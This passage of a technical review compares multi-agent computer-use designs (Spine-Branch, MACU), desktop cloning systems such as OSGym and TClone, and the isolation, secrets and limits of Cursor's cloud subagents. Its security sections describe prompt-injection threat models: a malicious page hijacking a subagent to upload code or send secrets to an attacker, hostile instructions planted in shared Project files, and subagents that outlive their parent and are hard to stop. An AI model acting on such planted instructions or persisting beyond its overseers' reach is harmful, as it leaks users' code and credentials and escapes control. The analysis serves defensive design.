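With the 60-step limit used in the main experiments, the advice changes at steps 31 and 46. The harness enforces the limit, but the subagent's model can ignore the advice.

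The notices improved Spine-Branch with all three subagent models and had mixed effects on MACU and the single agent. Most of the gain came from subagents that would otherwise have explored until they hit the limit. The notices also kept some weaker models from giving up early. With Qwen3.6-27B, six of 45 test tasks scored higher because the subagents did more work.

### Results on 200 long web tasks

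Zhang and colleagues compared Spine-Branch with MACU and a single agent on all 200 Odysseys tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the manager in both multi-agent systems.

| Subagent model | Success, single agent | Success, MACU | Success, Spine-Branch | Cost per task, single agent | Cost per task, MACU | Cost per task, Spine-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% | 28.5% | 44.0% | $0.00 | $1.46 | $0.44 |
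| GPT-5.4-mini | 42.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% | $2.00 | $12.23 | $8.06 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0% | 50.5% | 67.0% | $1.20 | $5.75 | $2.87 |

Spine-Branch succeeded on 6.0 to 16.5 percentage points more tasks than MACU and cost 34% to 70% less per task. With Qwen3.7-Plus, which did better alone than under MACU, Spine-Branch beat the single agent by 12 points. The 6.0-point advantage over MACU, with GPT-5.4-mini, is the least certain because Spine-Branch's score with that model varied by about 3 points across three evaluation runs.

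The costs cover model tokens but not machine time. They count the locally hosted Qwen3.6-27B as free, so the 70% saving with that model comes entirely from the manager. With Qwen, the subagents used about 13% more tokens and 6% more steps under Spine-Branch than under MACU. With the other two models, Spine-Branch took fewer steps than MACU, so it probably used less machine time.

The manager costs less because it no longer relays findings between subagents. With Qwen3.7-Plus, its token use fell from 721,000 per task to 138,000. Some of the reported costs are lower than the paper's stated prices imply. In the Qwen3.6-27B runs, MACU's manager used 492,000 tokens, which would cost at least $2.46 at the stated $5 per million, but the reported cost is $1.46. A discount for repeated input might explain the difference. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because Spine-Branch's advantage over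 MACU is larger at the stated prices.

Spine-Branch is expensive compared with a single agent. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it adds $1.67 per task and completes 12 more tasks per hundred, which works out to about $14 per additional success. With GPT-5.4-mini, each additional success costs about $27. Using a better model can cost less than adding Spine-Branch to a weaker one. Qwen3.7-Plus alone completed 55.0% of the tasks at $1.20 per task, while GPT-5.4-mini with Spine-Branch completed 64.5% at $8.06 per task.

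### How fair was the comparison?

Halving MACU's replanning budget to 5 may not have mattered much on most tasks, because its manager revised the plan only 2.6 times per task on average with Qwen3.6-27B. It could still have hurt results on the tasks that needed the most retries.

Five subagents with 60 steps each could take 300 steps in total, three times the single agent's limit. That limit probably made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini, which stopped after an average of 38 steps when working alone. The two Qwen models averaged 67 and 74, so some of their runs probably reached the limit. Extra steps can help a single agent a lot, as Jang and colleagues found with Opus 4.6, so a single agent with 300 steps would have been a fairer comparison for Spine-Branch.

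Spine-Branch's 44.0% is also not directly comparable with MACU's 34.0%, because the two papers report very different scores for a single Qwen3.6-27B agent. Zhang and colleagues report 24.0%, while the MACU paper reports 8.5%, even though its agent had twice as many steps.

### How much the extra machines contributed

Zhang and colleagues blame MACU's poor result with Qwen3.7-Plus mainly on lost machine state. They tested the parts of their own system on 45 tasks, 15 at each difficulty level. In the branch-only version, every subagent gets a fresh machine, and only artifacts pass between machines. In the spine-only version, the subagents work one after another on a single line of machines.

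| Arrangement | Success | Actions per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.2% | 91.9 | $1.16 |
| MACU | 57.8% | 288.1 | $4.53 |
| Branch-only | 66.7% | 258.9 | $2.54 |
| Spine-only | 71.1% | 261.7 | $2.37 |
| Spine-Branch | 73.3% | 203.8 | $2.20 |

Lost state can't fully explain why Spine-Branch completed 33 tasks and MACU only 26. The branch-only version passed on no machine state and still completed 30, four more than MACU. MACU's tendency to cancel work may have contributed to the gap. In the full test with Qwen3.6-27B, 10.8% of MACU's subtasks ended within ten steps, compared with 3.5% of Spine-Branch's.

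The spine-only result is the most useful for deciding how many machines to provide. This version completed 32 tasks, four more than the single agent and one fewer than the full system, even though its subagents never worked in parallel. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving each part of the task to a subagent with a fresh context and a new allowance of steps. A developer could get that improvement with one desktop at a time. Parallel branches cut the number of actions by 22% and should shorten the wait, but the paper gives no running times for Odysseys. With only 45 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks could be chance.

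The manager's ability also matters. When GPT-5.4-mini served as both manager and subagent, success on the 45 tasks rose from 44.4% for the single agent to 55.6%, so Spine-Branch can help without a stronger model as manager. When GPT-5.4-mini managed Qwen3.7-Plus, the gain over the single agent was only one task. GPT-5.4-mini's plans had nearly the same number of spine and branch subtasks as Opus 4.8's, so it requested about as many machines, but they improved results less. The researchers attribute this to poorer instructions and summaries.

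### When extra machines do not pay

Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop and web tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Programs grade the final state of a single VM and give partial credit.

The researchers ran the 65 tasks for which their manager planned at least one branch, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The single agent could take up to 300 steps and each subagent up to 180. Each task had to finish within 90 minutes and each subtask within 60.

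The single agent averaged 0.22 out of 1, and Spine-Branch averaged 0.16. The single agent also needed fewer steps (74 versus 127). Spine-Branch ran out of time on 21 tasks, while the single agent never did. On the 44 tasks Spine-Branch finished, the two were practically equal, at 0.224 and 0.220. A longer time limit might therefore have closed the gap, but the extra machines would still have brought no visible gain.

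The manager had often created branches for trivial work. In one task, a subagent on its own machine read a simple PDF, which takes only a few steps. In two others, branches gathered small pieces of information without shortening the main editing job. Starting a machine and passing on the result took more effort than the work itself.

This happened even though the manager's prompt already told it to split only independent work, to prefer a few large subtasks and not to invent extra sources. The researchers' revised rule adds a condition on size: a subtask should get its own branch only if it is both independent and non-trivial. The prompt's other rules decide where the work should run:

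- A subtask belongs on the spine if it has to continue a live session, such as adding an item to a shopping cart and then checking out.
- It also belongs there if it builds up state that the user wants to keep and that would be expensive to recreate, such as many open tabs.
- It belongs on a branch if its result is cheap to hand over, such as a price or a web address. An online document also qualifies, because it remains at its address after the machine is gone.
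- If several research subtasks can start together, the one whose state is hardest to rebuild should begin the spine. This costs no time, because the branches run alongside it.

Under the revised rule, 19 of the 108 tasks (about 18%) were worth splitting. On those, Spine-Branch scored 0.17 and the single agent 0.12, with no timeouts. The rule is sensible, but these results are weak support for it, because Spine-Branch fully completed only one of the 19 tasks and the single agent none, and the researchers derived the rule from failures on the same benchmark.

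GPT-5.6 Luna also did poorly on these tasks, fully completing five of the 65 when working alone. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 as fully completing 44.33% of the benchmark's tasks. A stronger agent might make better use of a second machine, or it might finish alone before the second machine was any help.

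## OSGym and TClone: the cost of starting and copying a desktop machine

An extra machine is easier to justify when it starts quickly and takes little of the host's disk and memory. Much of the work on reducing these demands comes from people who train computer-use agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that needs hundreds or thousands of desktops at once. Their methods also suit subagents, but training desktops usually start clean, while a subagent may start on a copy of a desktop where the user is logged in.

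### Copy-on-write, block by block

A virtual machine's disk is usually one large file on the host, which the host's file system stores as many small blocks. An ordinary copy of the file duplicates every block, including the operating system and browser that all the machines have in common. Copy-on-write duplicates only the list of where the blocks are:

1. The provisioner creates a disk whose list points to the blocks of the base image. No file contents move, so this is quick even for a large image.
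2. When the machine reads block 7,000, the host follows the list to the shared block.
3. When the machine first changes block 7,000, the host writes the new version to a free block and updates this machine's list. The other machines' lists still point to the original.
4. When the provisioner deletes the machine, the host frees only the blocks that belong to that machine alone.

Full copies of an image of size *S* for *N* machines take *N* × *S* of storage. Copy-on-write takes *S* + *N* × *d*, where *d* is the average size of each machine's changes. For example, 100 full copies of a 20 GB image take 2,000 GB, while one shared image plus 2 GB of changes per machine takes 20 + 100 × 2 = 220 GB.

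The saving shrinks as each machine changes more of its disk. If each of the 100 machines downloads the same 5 GB update after it starts, the host stores the update 100 times and the total rises to 720 GB. Adding the update to the base image instead would bring the total to 225 GB. The host can also run out of space while every machine is still within its own 20 GB, so the provisioner has to monitor the host's disk as well as the virtual disks.

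Some systems copy whole files instead of blocks. OverlayFS, which many containers use, copies a file in full the first time a program changes any part of it. It also slows down when copies are layered on other copies. Huang and colleagues, who built the desktop-forking system TClone, found that reading a shared file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no layers beneath it and 5.7 milliseconds with 50.

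### OSGym: 128 desktops on one server

*OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used block-level copy-on-write to run desktops for training. Each desktop is a VM inside a Docker container and starts from a 24 GB image. With 128 VMs on one physical server, full copies took 3.1 TB, while copy-on-write disks took 366 GB, or 88% less. Excluding the shared image, each VM used about 2.7 GB. The time to prepare one disk fell from 30 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

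The 0.8 seconds covers only the disk, and the VM still has to boot. Qin and colleagues found that creating VMs on demand was slow and fragile, so each server keeps a warm pool of 128 VMs and resets them between tasks.

Each desktop has its own manager program, which watches for crashes and restarts the desktop, so one failure doesn't stop the others. OSGym retries a failed action up to ten times by default, and moves the task to another desktop if the first can't be recovered. It won't create a VM if less than 10% or less than 8 GB of the server's memory is free. This check also counts VMs that are still starting, so a burst of requests can't bypass it. The model doesn't control this limit, which protects the server but not the customer's budget.

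The cost of a desktop depends heavily on the server:

| Server | Desktops | Cost per desktop per day | Cost per server per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 cores, 192 GB of memory | 36 | $2.10 | $76 |
| 96 cores, 768 GB of memory | 128 | $0.78 | $100 |
| 88 cores, 768 GB of memory | 128 | $0.23 | $29 |

Desktops rarely need the processor at the same moment, so many can share it. Memory is harder to share because each desktop keeps its memory occupied. At these prices, moving from the first server to the second costs $24 more a day and makes room for 92 more desktops. The further drop to $0.23 comes from renting a cheaper server. OSGym's advertised cost of $0.20 to $0.30 therefore applies only to the third row with the server full. A developer who rented that server for four subagents would pay about $7 a day for each.

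In the largest test, 1,024 desktops recorded 2,863 task attempts in 121 seconds, for $43 in machine rental. This time excludes machine setup, so the result shows how well desktops work in parallel once they are running, but not how fast they start.

### What a fork of a running desktop must copy

OSGym's desktops start from a clean disk. A subagent that has to continue a live session also needs the running programs, and TClone provides them by forking the desktop, or cloning it while it runs. TClone runs desktops in containers, and a fork has to deal with five kinds of state:

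- **Processes.** Programs on a desktop know one another by process number and by which program started which. Linux has a standard call, `fork()`, that copies a single process and makes the copy a child of the original. Using it on each program separately would scramble these relationships. TClone instead records the whole family tree and rebuilds it in a new container, with the same process numbers as seen from inside.
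- **Memory.** A module added to the host's kernel points the clone at the original's memory pages and blocks direct writes to them. The first time either side changes a page, the kernel gives it a private copy. This is the same method as for disk blocks.
- **Display.** The software that draws the windows runs inside the container, so each clone gets its own windows, pointer and clipboard. The buffers that hold the screen image change constantly, and TClone gives each clone its own.
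- **Files.** Each clone gets a copy-on-write view of the disk. TClone also shares the file contents that the host keeps in memory, because ordinary copy-on-write saves disk space but can still load the same block into memory once per clone.
- **Network connections.** TClone rebuilds connections between programs inside the desktop. It closes connections to outside servers, which expect one client at the other end, and each clone has to connect again.

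The original desktop pauses only while TClone records this information, and no memory contents move during the pause. TClone writes a permanent snapshot to disk afterwards, in the background. CRIU, the standard Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs, writes everything to disk and then reads it back, so the clone can't start until both steps finish.

### How much time and memory forking saves

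Huang and colleagues tested TClone on a desktop PC with 32 GB of memory. It cloned a workspace up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. With 16 clones at once, TClone took about 10 seconds and used 9 GB of memory, while CRIU took more than 50 seconds and used about 14 GB. Most of TClone's remaining delay comes from collecting information about each process, and one test desktop running the Chromium browser had 168 processes.

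Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM. That gain depends on how often an agent clones its desktop. The agent in this test cloned within its normal loop to try alternative actions, and with KVM or CRIU the model's own work took less than half of the running time. A manager that hands out a few large subtasks would benefit much less. MACU's median Odysseys task took 110 minutes, so preparing seven machines one after another, at 30 seconds each, would add only three and a half minutes.

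The comparison with ordinary KVM cloning also overstates the memory advantage of containers, because some microVM systems can share memory between clones too. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the TClone group, included one such system, AgentENV, which runs on Firecracker. For one OSWorld desktop and 16 forks, the group's new container system used 10.0 GB of memory, AgentENV 12.3 GB and CRIU 17.8 GB. The new system and AgentENV each needed about 0.5 GB per additional fork.

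AgentENV took 1.2 times as long over a full round of OSWorld training. The server's processors were overloaded, and programs in a microVM have to wait for processor time twice, once in the guest and once on the host. Huang and colleagues consider container isolation sufficient for their training tasks. For a subagent that browses the open web, however, giving every copy its own kernel looks worth the extra 2.3 GB across 16 forks.

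Many companies and cloud providers won't let users install a kernel module, which TClone needs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *TimeTravelContainer* by building on gVisor, whose user-space kernel already tracks a container's processes, files and memory. Their system needs neither a modified kernel nor administrator rights. It cut the time to clone a chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds, but they didn't measure office desktops. It can also save an idle copy's private memory to disk and restore it later, which would be useful for finished machines that a manager such as MACU's may want to resume.

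All the copies can also run inside one VM. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system in which each attempt at a task has its own processes and files but shares the guest's kernel with the others. If each customer has a separate VM, a hypervisor still separates a hijacked attempt from other customers, but its isolation from the same customer's other attempts is weaker.

### CUA-Sandbox: sharing the running software

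Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) question whether each agent needs its own running software. *CUA-Sandbox* describes a system that starts an application once and keeps a separate "state capsule" for each agent, with that agent's files, database changes and browser profile. In their shopping example, two agents use the same web server. When agent A adds a product to its cart, the system attaches A's identity to the request and writes the change to A's branch of the database, so agent B's cart doesn't change. On a desktop, each agent also keeps its own display and settings.

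With eight OSWorld desktops running at once, memory per desktop fell from 2.6 GB under Docker to 0.8 GB, and preparation time fell from 20.8 seconds to 5.8. The system completed about three times as many runs per second. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 6.2 times the throughput, 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less added storage. These come from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, but the detailed table in the appendix gives about 4.3, 1.7 and 390 for the same test. The web figures also matter less for ordinary subagents, such as one booking a real flight, because they don't host the websites they use. In these benchmarks, every environment hosts its own copy of the website, which CUA-Sandbox can then share.

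The cost is a weaker guarantee of isolation. If *W*<sub>i</sub> is everything that agent *i* can change, Yan and colleagues require

*W*<sub>i</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>j</sub> = ∅ for *i* ≠ *j*

so no two agents can change the same thing. With separate VMs, the hypervisor enforces this for each machine's memory and virtual disk, whatever software is inside. In CUA-Sandbox, it holds only if the developers have identified every place where the application keeps changeable data and have directed each one to the right capsule. A cache that they overlooked could show one agent another's data. An attacker who took over a shared process could reach the data of every agent it serves, because there is no kernel or hypervisor boundary between them.

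Yan and colleagues give an agent a private copy of any component that they can't safely separate, which reduces the savings. In 100 trials, they also reset an agent's state while requests were still in progress. Their method never mixed old and new state, while a simpler one did so every time. This is good evidence that resets work, but the trials did not include an attacker. Sharing software this way seems reasonable for training runs that all belong to one developer, but it is a poor choice for subagents that hold different users' data or have different permissions.

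### How many desktops developers claim to run

The largest figures come from companies describing their own training systems. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at the Chinese technology company Meituan, says its platform can sustain over 100,000 sandboxes at once and start tens of thousands within a minute, but gives no measurements to support either figure. Its computer-use sandboxes are full VMs inside Docker containers, as in OSGym. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims more than 2,000 VMs at once, each typically with a fixed base image and a disposable layer of changes.

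According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training that model raised demand to millions of concurrent sandboxes. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that developed the model, says it increased the number of containers per server from roughly 1,000 to more than 2,500 before performance suffered. That is about 20 times OSGym's 128, but a container that only runs code needs far fewer resources than a desktop VM.

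At the 128 desktops per server that OSGym measured, the 100,000 desktops in EvoCUA's claim would need 782 servers. Renting them would cost about $23,000 a day at OSGym's lowest price and $78,000 at its middle one. A large company could afford this, so the claim is plausible, but an agent with no limit on requesting machines could also run up such a bill.

### How cloning multiplies secrets

A clone inherits its parent's logins, so if the provisioner makes 16 clones of a desktop signed in to a company's email account, 17 desktops can read and send email through that account. TClone closes the connection to the mail server, but each clone still has the session cookie and can reconnect without a password. Because they all use the same session, it is hard to tell afterwards which subagent sent a message. Revoking the session would lock every clone out of the email, but it would also log out the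 user.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes two less visible problems. First, a snapshot saves a running machine's memory to disk, including passwords and encryption keys that a programmer may have meant to keep only in memory. Anyone who can read the snapshot file may be able to recover them. Second, cloning duplicates values that should be unique. Software generates random numbers from an internal state, so clones that start with the same state can generate the same numbers. They might create identical request numbers or reuse a nonce, a number that some encryption methods may use only once. Reusing a nonce can let an attacker read or forge messages.

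Clones made from one snapshot can also share a memory layout. Operating systems normally place programs at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who finds a bug doesn't know which addresses to target. With a shared layout, an attacker who learns the addresses in one clone may know them for the rest.

*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) suggests remedies for the last two problems. The processor's hardware random number generator can make the clones' operating systems produce different random numbers, but application libraries may continue from the copied state. The provisioner can replace the snapshot regularly, so that fewer clones share a memory layout, or rearrange each clone's memory as it loads. Restarting an application should also give it fresh random state, but may destroy the live session that the clone was meant to preserve.

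To protect copied logins, TClone limits what each clone can reach. Huang and colleagues record which files, devices and system calls an application uses when a person operates it, and allow the clone only those. On OSWorld tasks, applications needed roughly a quarter of the available system calls and a tiny fraction of more than 100,000 files. A clone made for browsing therefore has no access to the keys for the user's servers. Agents sometimes run scripts that a person wouldn't, so some tasks need extra permissions, and system administration needs its own policy. The rules also can't remove a cookie that the browser already has in memory, so a subagent that controls the browser can use the login without opening any file.

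TClone can also restrict a clone's network access, or hold actions that affect outside systems until someone approves them. These controls have to apply before the action, because deleting a clone doesn't recall an email or cancel a payment. The most reliable protection is to take the snapshot before anyone logs in and give each subagent its own account or token with only the permissions it needs. An administrator can then revoke one subagent's access without affecting the others. However, each subagent has to log in and rebuild its session, and some websites don't offer limited accounts.

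## Cursor: subagents that share the parent's desktop and subagents that get their own machine

A subagent that works on its parent's desktop can use the browser session already open there, so it doesn't need its own clone or login. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, uses this arrangement when an agent has to click through a program. It can give a subagent a separate VM for other work.

Cursor's cloud agents, which write and test code in the company's cloud instead of on a developer's laptop, use both arrangements. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, each cloud agent gets its own Firecracker microVM with a copy of the code repository. The machine has a full desktop, so the agent can start the program it changed, try it with mouse and keyboard, and record a video. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it is merged into the main code.

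Cursor reports rapid growth in its own use of these agents. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* (Nelle and Robbins) says they account for more than 30% of the pull requests merged inside the company. *What we've learned building cloud agents* (Ma) puts the share at more than 40%, and *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* (Pertschuk, September 2026) puts it at more than 60%. Cursor sells the product, and its figures don't show how large the changes were or how much correction they needed.

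### A shared desktop for computer use

A cloud agent can call a computer-use subagent, which has its own prompt, choice of model and screen recorder. Ma says the parent and subagent share a machine, including its remote desktop and Chrome browser. The parent can therefore also control the browser directly with a script. Cursor uses a separate subagent because, in Ma's view, models aren't quite ready to handle computer use on their own.

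This protects the parent's context. Cursor's documentation on delegation, *Subagents*, describes a similar browser subagent that returns only the relevant results, which keeps screenshots and page code out of the parent's context. Sharing the machine also saves setup. If the parent has already started a test website and signed in, the subagent can begin clicking at once.

Sharing a desktop offers no protection between the two agents. A malicious web page that hijacks the subagent can act on the machine that holds the parent's files, cookies and running programs. The agents can also interfere with each other. Cursor's subagents can run in the foreground, where the parent waits for the result, or in the background, where the parent keeps working. A parent that keeps working can run a browser script that changes the page between the subagent's screenshot and its next click.

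Subagents on the same machine also inherit all of the parent's tools. A developer can mark a subagent as read-only, which blocks file edits and commands that change the system.

### A separate machine and code branch

A user who types `/in-cloud` sends the next task to a cloud subagent. This subagent works on its own VM and its own branch (a separate line of changes to the code), according to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup and Cloud Subagents in Agents Window*. The parent can keep working on the user's laptop or in the cloud.

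In that case a person requests the machine. In August 2026, Cursor extended the feature so that the parent agent can start several at once, for instance when the user asks for a group of bug-testing subagents, each with its own environment. Without such a request, subagents share the parent's copy of the code and can overwrite one another's edits. Subagents can also be isolated with Git worktrees, which are additional working folders on the same machine, but these separate only the edits.

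The new VM starts from the environment the team saved for the repository, with a fresh copy of the code. The subagent receives only the instruction that the parent writes, not the parent's conversation. The new VM doesn't copy the parent's live sessions, which make desktop clones risky, but the saved environment can still contain a login. It is a snapshot of a VM's disk, where browsers keep cookies, so if someone signs in to a website during setup, every machine that starts from the snapshot may be signed in as well. Cursor deletes a snapshot after 90 days without use, and customers can't delete one sooner, so they have to revoke the session at the website.

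A separate VM prevents collisions and protects the user's laptop and the parent's running programs from faulty commands. Information can still pass between agents by other routes. The *Security overview* says that one agent cannot see another's code, environment or state, but *Capabilities* describes a diagnostics tool that lets an agent fetch transcripts of the same user's other runs, which can include code and secrets. A team administrator's agent can fetch transcripts from across the team, for repositories the administrator can already open. Administrators can turn the tool off.

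Cursor's Projects feature adds another route for an attack to spread. *Introducing Projects* (Robbins and Lindh, September 2026) describes a coordinator agent that directs other agents over months of work. The agents share a set of files that syncs to every machine they use, including the user's own computer, and they save what they learn in those files for later agents to follow. A hijacked agent could save hostile instructions in the same files, and these would remain after its VM was deleted.

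### Why the agent loop runs outside the machine

In Cursor's early cloud agent beta, each worker server picked up an agent and ran its loop to completion. Ma says the beta often had only "one 9 of reliability", or about 90%. Tasks took hours, and an outage at the model provider or a failed server could interrupt them at any point.

Cursor then moved the loop to Temporal, software that records the progress of a long-running program so that another server can continue it after a failure. The current design keeps apart three things that a simple agent program holds in one place:

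- The agent loop runs in Temporal. It calls the model and sends the resulting tool calls to a machine.
- The machine state, meaning the files, running programs and desktop, stays on the VM.
- The conversation state, meaning the messages and tool results, goes into a separate store that only adds entries and sends updates to the user's screen.

Cursor can now put a VM to sleep while the agent waits for an answer, then wake or replace it without the agent losing its place in the task. It can also take VMs from a warm pool. According to Ma, the move raised reliability above 99%, and runs can last for weeks. Temporal handles more than 50 million actions a day for Cursor, although these are steps in managing the agents, not clicks on a screen.

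The conversation is easier to recover than the desktop. If a step fails after the user has seen part of its output, the user's app can remove the partial text and show the new attempt, but it can't undo a click in the same way. If a click submits an order and the VM fails before the agent receives the result, a retry could submit the order twice unless the agent first checks what happened.

Because of this separation, destroying the VM does not by itself stop the agent. The programs on the VM end, but the agent's loop is still running elsewhere and may continue on another machine.

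### When a subagent outlives its parent

Ma mentions that a subagent "might even outlive its parent". For example, a parent might start a cloud subagent to repair failing tests, then finish its own work and end. The subagent can carry on because it has its own loop, machine and branch. A cloud agent delivers its result as a pull request, so the work isn't lost when the parent is no longer there to collect it.

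The run and its machine belong to the user. A cloud agent can access only the repositories that the user who triggered it can already access, and its run appears among that user's runs. The user's plan pays for the model's tokens, and Cursor currently pays for the machine. An orphan therefore costs the user nothing while it is idle, but it adds token charges while it keeps working.

A subagent with its own VM can be hard to stop. Cursor puts an idle VM to sleep and later deletes it, but this doesn't stop an agent that stays busy, and a sleeping agent may wake again. Cloud agents automatically subscribe to the pull requests they create, so a failed test or a new comment can restart them for up to 180 days. Cursor stops making automatic test repairs after ten on one pull request, but a comment could still wake a subagent months after its parent finished, when the person who started it may have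 forgotten about it. On a public repository, a stranger could post that comment.

The *Subagents* documentation explains how to resume a subagent by its ID but gives no command that stops a parent and all its descendants. In the forum thread *What is maximum sub agent creation limit?*, the user He_Ro asked how to stop all subagents from one place. A Cursor employee answered the rest of the post but not that question.

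### Network access, secrets and credentials

Cloud agents have unrestricted internet access by default. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* lists two stricter settings, one that allows a default set of domains plus the customer's additions and one that allows only the domains the customer names. A saved environment's setting overrides the user's, which overrides the team's default. Only administrators on the Enterprise plan can lock one policy for everyone. On other plans, an administrator can recommend a strict policy, but any member can loosen it.

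Even the strictest setting leaves Cursor's own services and code-hosting providers reachable, because the agent needs them. Attackers can also open accounts with those providers, so a malicious page could contain a key to the attacker's repository and instructions for the agent to upload the code there.

Cursor offers "Runtime Secrets" for passwords and keys. Programs on the VM can read these secrets, but Cursor removes them from transcripts, tool results and commits. This prevents accidental disclosure but not theft, because a hijacked agent can run a command that sends a secret to an outside address without seeing its value. The customer also needs a network policy to prevent that.

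Some credentials can stay off the machine. When an agent uses an outside service over HTTP through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, Cursor's servers hold the login and forward the call. If the MCP server runs on the VM, the agent can read its credentials. For cloud accounts, the VM can request short-lived identity tokens instead of storing a permanent key. A stolen token soon expires, but a hijacked agent can request new ones for as long as it controls the machine.

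### Acting without approval

Cloud agents run every terminal command without asking. Ma's reason is that a developer at a laptop notices when an agent is waiting for permission, but a cloud agent could wait for hours before anyone checks on it. Cursor therefore prompts cloud agents to be more autonomous than local ones.

In its October 2025 security guidance for local agents, Cursor required approval for each command by default and advised against the "Run Everything" setting. The VM partly justifies looser rules for cloud agents, since a destructive command there ruins only a replaceable machine. It protects much less against theft, because the code and secrets are on the VM and one command can send them out over an open connection. Cursor acknowledges this risk in its documentation.

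The *Security overview* argues that an unattended agent can be safer than a developer's laptop if it has network restrictions and minimal permissions. That is plausible, but Cursor doesn't restrict network access by default, so the argument applies only to customers who have changed that setting. The overview also relies on human review of pull requests. Review can catch bad code, but it happens too late to prevent data theft, and people tend to review less as agents do more. Robbins and Lindh describe engineers who review less as the agents' fixes hold up, and one Project on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day.

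Other companies avoid the wait without granting everything. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex has full internet access while setup scripts install software, but loses it by default before the coding agent takes over. Docker's agent software automatically refuses any call from a background agent that needs approval, unless the user approved such calls beforehand. These defaults will make some tasks fail, but a failed task is usually easier to fix than a leaked key.

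Automatic commands inside a disposable VM seem reasonable to me only in combination with a restricted network, and Cursor's default lacks that half.

Customers can add their own controls with hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in an agent's work. A hook can block a command or the launch of a subagent, and no person needs to be present.

### Self-hosted pools: the customer's software creates the machines

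According to Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run*, the company's own VMs meet the needs of over 80% of its customers. For the rest, such as companies whose rules require code to run inside their own network, Cursor expanded its support for self-hosted machines in September 2026. The agent loop stays in Cursor's cloud, while a small program on the customer's machine, called a worker, carries out the tool calls. Workers wait in pools, which are named queues for a team's requests.

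E2B's *Cursor*, a guide from the sandbox supplier E2B, shows how a pool can create machines on demand:

1. A user sends a task to the pool from Cursor, Slack or another connected service, and the request enters a queue at Cursor.
2. A dispatcher, which the customer runs in an E2B sandbox, watches the queue. If it has fewer than its maximum number of workers, 20 by default, it claims the request. Otherwise the request stays in the queue.
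3. The dispatcher uses the customer's E2B key to create one sandbox for that request.
4. The worker in the sandbox copies the repository and opens an outbound connection to Cursor. An E2B proxy supplies the Git credentials, so the dispatcher never writes them to the worker.
5. Cursor's loop sends tool calls over the connection, and the worker returns the results.
6. When the worker goes idle, its sandbox pauses until a follow-up message arrives. If the customer has turned this feature off, the dispatcher deletes the sandbox.

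The agent can trigger a request for a machine, but only the dispatcher can create one. By default, the dispatcher checks only whether it has capacity, not whether the task justifies a machine. Customers who want stricter rules can write their own controller, and Cursor's *Team Pools* mentions quotas as one reason to do so. Cursor's standard controller passes the user, the repository and the request's ID to the script that starts a machine. It doesn't pass a parent agent's ID, so the script can count machines per user but can't use these fields to identify which ones belong to the same tree of subagents.

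How strong the isolation is also depends on the script. It can start a container, a Kubernetes pod, or just another process on an existing server. With only a process, the agent has its own worker but not its own machine.

Cursor's sample script copies the controller's Cursor key into the container where the agent runs commands. The key can't create sandboxes at E2B, but it can claim queued requests and connect workers to the pool. If a hijacked agent read the key, an attacker could connect their own machine and receive colleagues' tasks. A key limited to one repository would reduce the damage.

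Even with self-hosting, some data leaves the customer's network. The model runs outside that network, so the parts of files it reads have to be sent there. The worker also uploads screenshots and videos to Cursor unless the customer blocks these uploads.

### Limits and machine time

Cursor doesn't charge separately for the VMs it hosts. In February 2026, Cursor still had a notice on its pricing page that VM time "will be priced in the future". In a later reply to FirefoxMetzger's forum question *What is the pricing structure for using Cloud Agents?*, a Cursor employee confirmed that users pay only for the model's tokens but wouldn't say whether this will last. GitHub does charge for the processor time, memory and stored snapshots of its Copilot cloud sandboxes.

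Customers with their own pools pay for the machines. E2B charges $0.000028 per second for a sandbox with two virtual processors, or about 10 cents an hour. Twenty sandboxes running around the clock would cost about $48 a day, plus the cost of tokens.

Several limits apply to the number of agents and machines:

| What the limit covers | Limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agents running at once | 8 on the Pro plan, more on higher plans | The total over a long task |
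| Levels of subagents | Two below the main agent | The number on each level |
| Subagents on the user's own computer | No fixed number | Everything up to the point where the computer fails |
| Self-hosted workers | 200 per user, 1,000 per team | How the team divides them among tasks |
| Workers under E2B's dispatcher | 20 at once by default | The total over a long task |

The Pro figure comes from an employee's answer in *Clarification on Cloud Agent Limits*, so it is less certain than the documented figures. On local machines, the limit depends on the hardware. When He_Ro tried to start about 40 subagents at once, the main agent lost its connection to the user's files.

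Even two levels can produce 110 subagents, if the main agent and each of its direct subagents start ten (10 + 100). The documentation also doesn't specify whether a cloud subagent, which is itself a cloud agent, starts a new count. Robbins and Lindh advertise Projects that delegate to "thousands of subagents", which a cap on simultaneous agents would allow if the subagents run in turn.

The remaining control is the spending limit that users set before running their first cloud agent. It covers tokens, and Cursor estimates that five parallel subagents use roughly five times as many tokens as one agent. But as long as hosted machine time is free, the limit doesn't discourage an agent from keeping a VM it barely uses.

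## Devin and Manus: full copies of the agent and limits on their spending

Devin, Cognition's software engineering agent, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, give each subagent its own virtual machine and the full abilities of the agent that started it. Both companies meter this work and can limit what a single subagent spends, but that limit gives little protection against a large bill if the number of subagents can grow.

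### A Devin that starts other Devins

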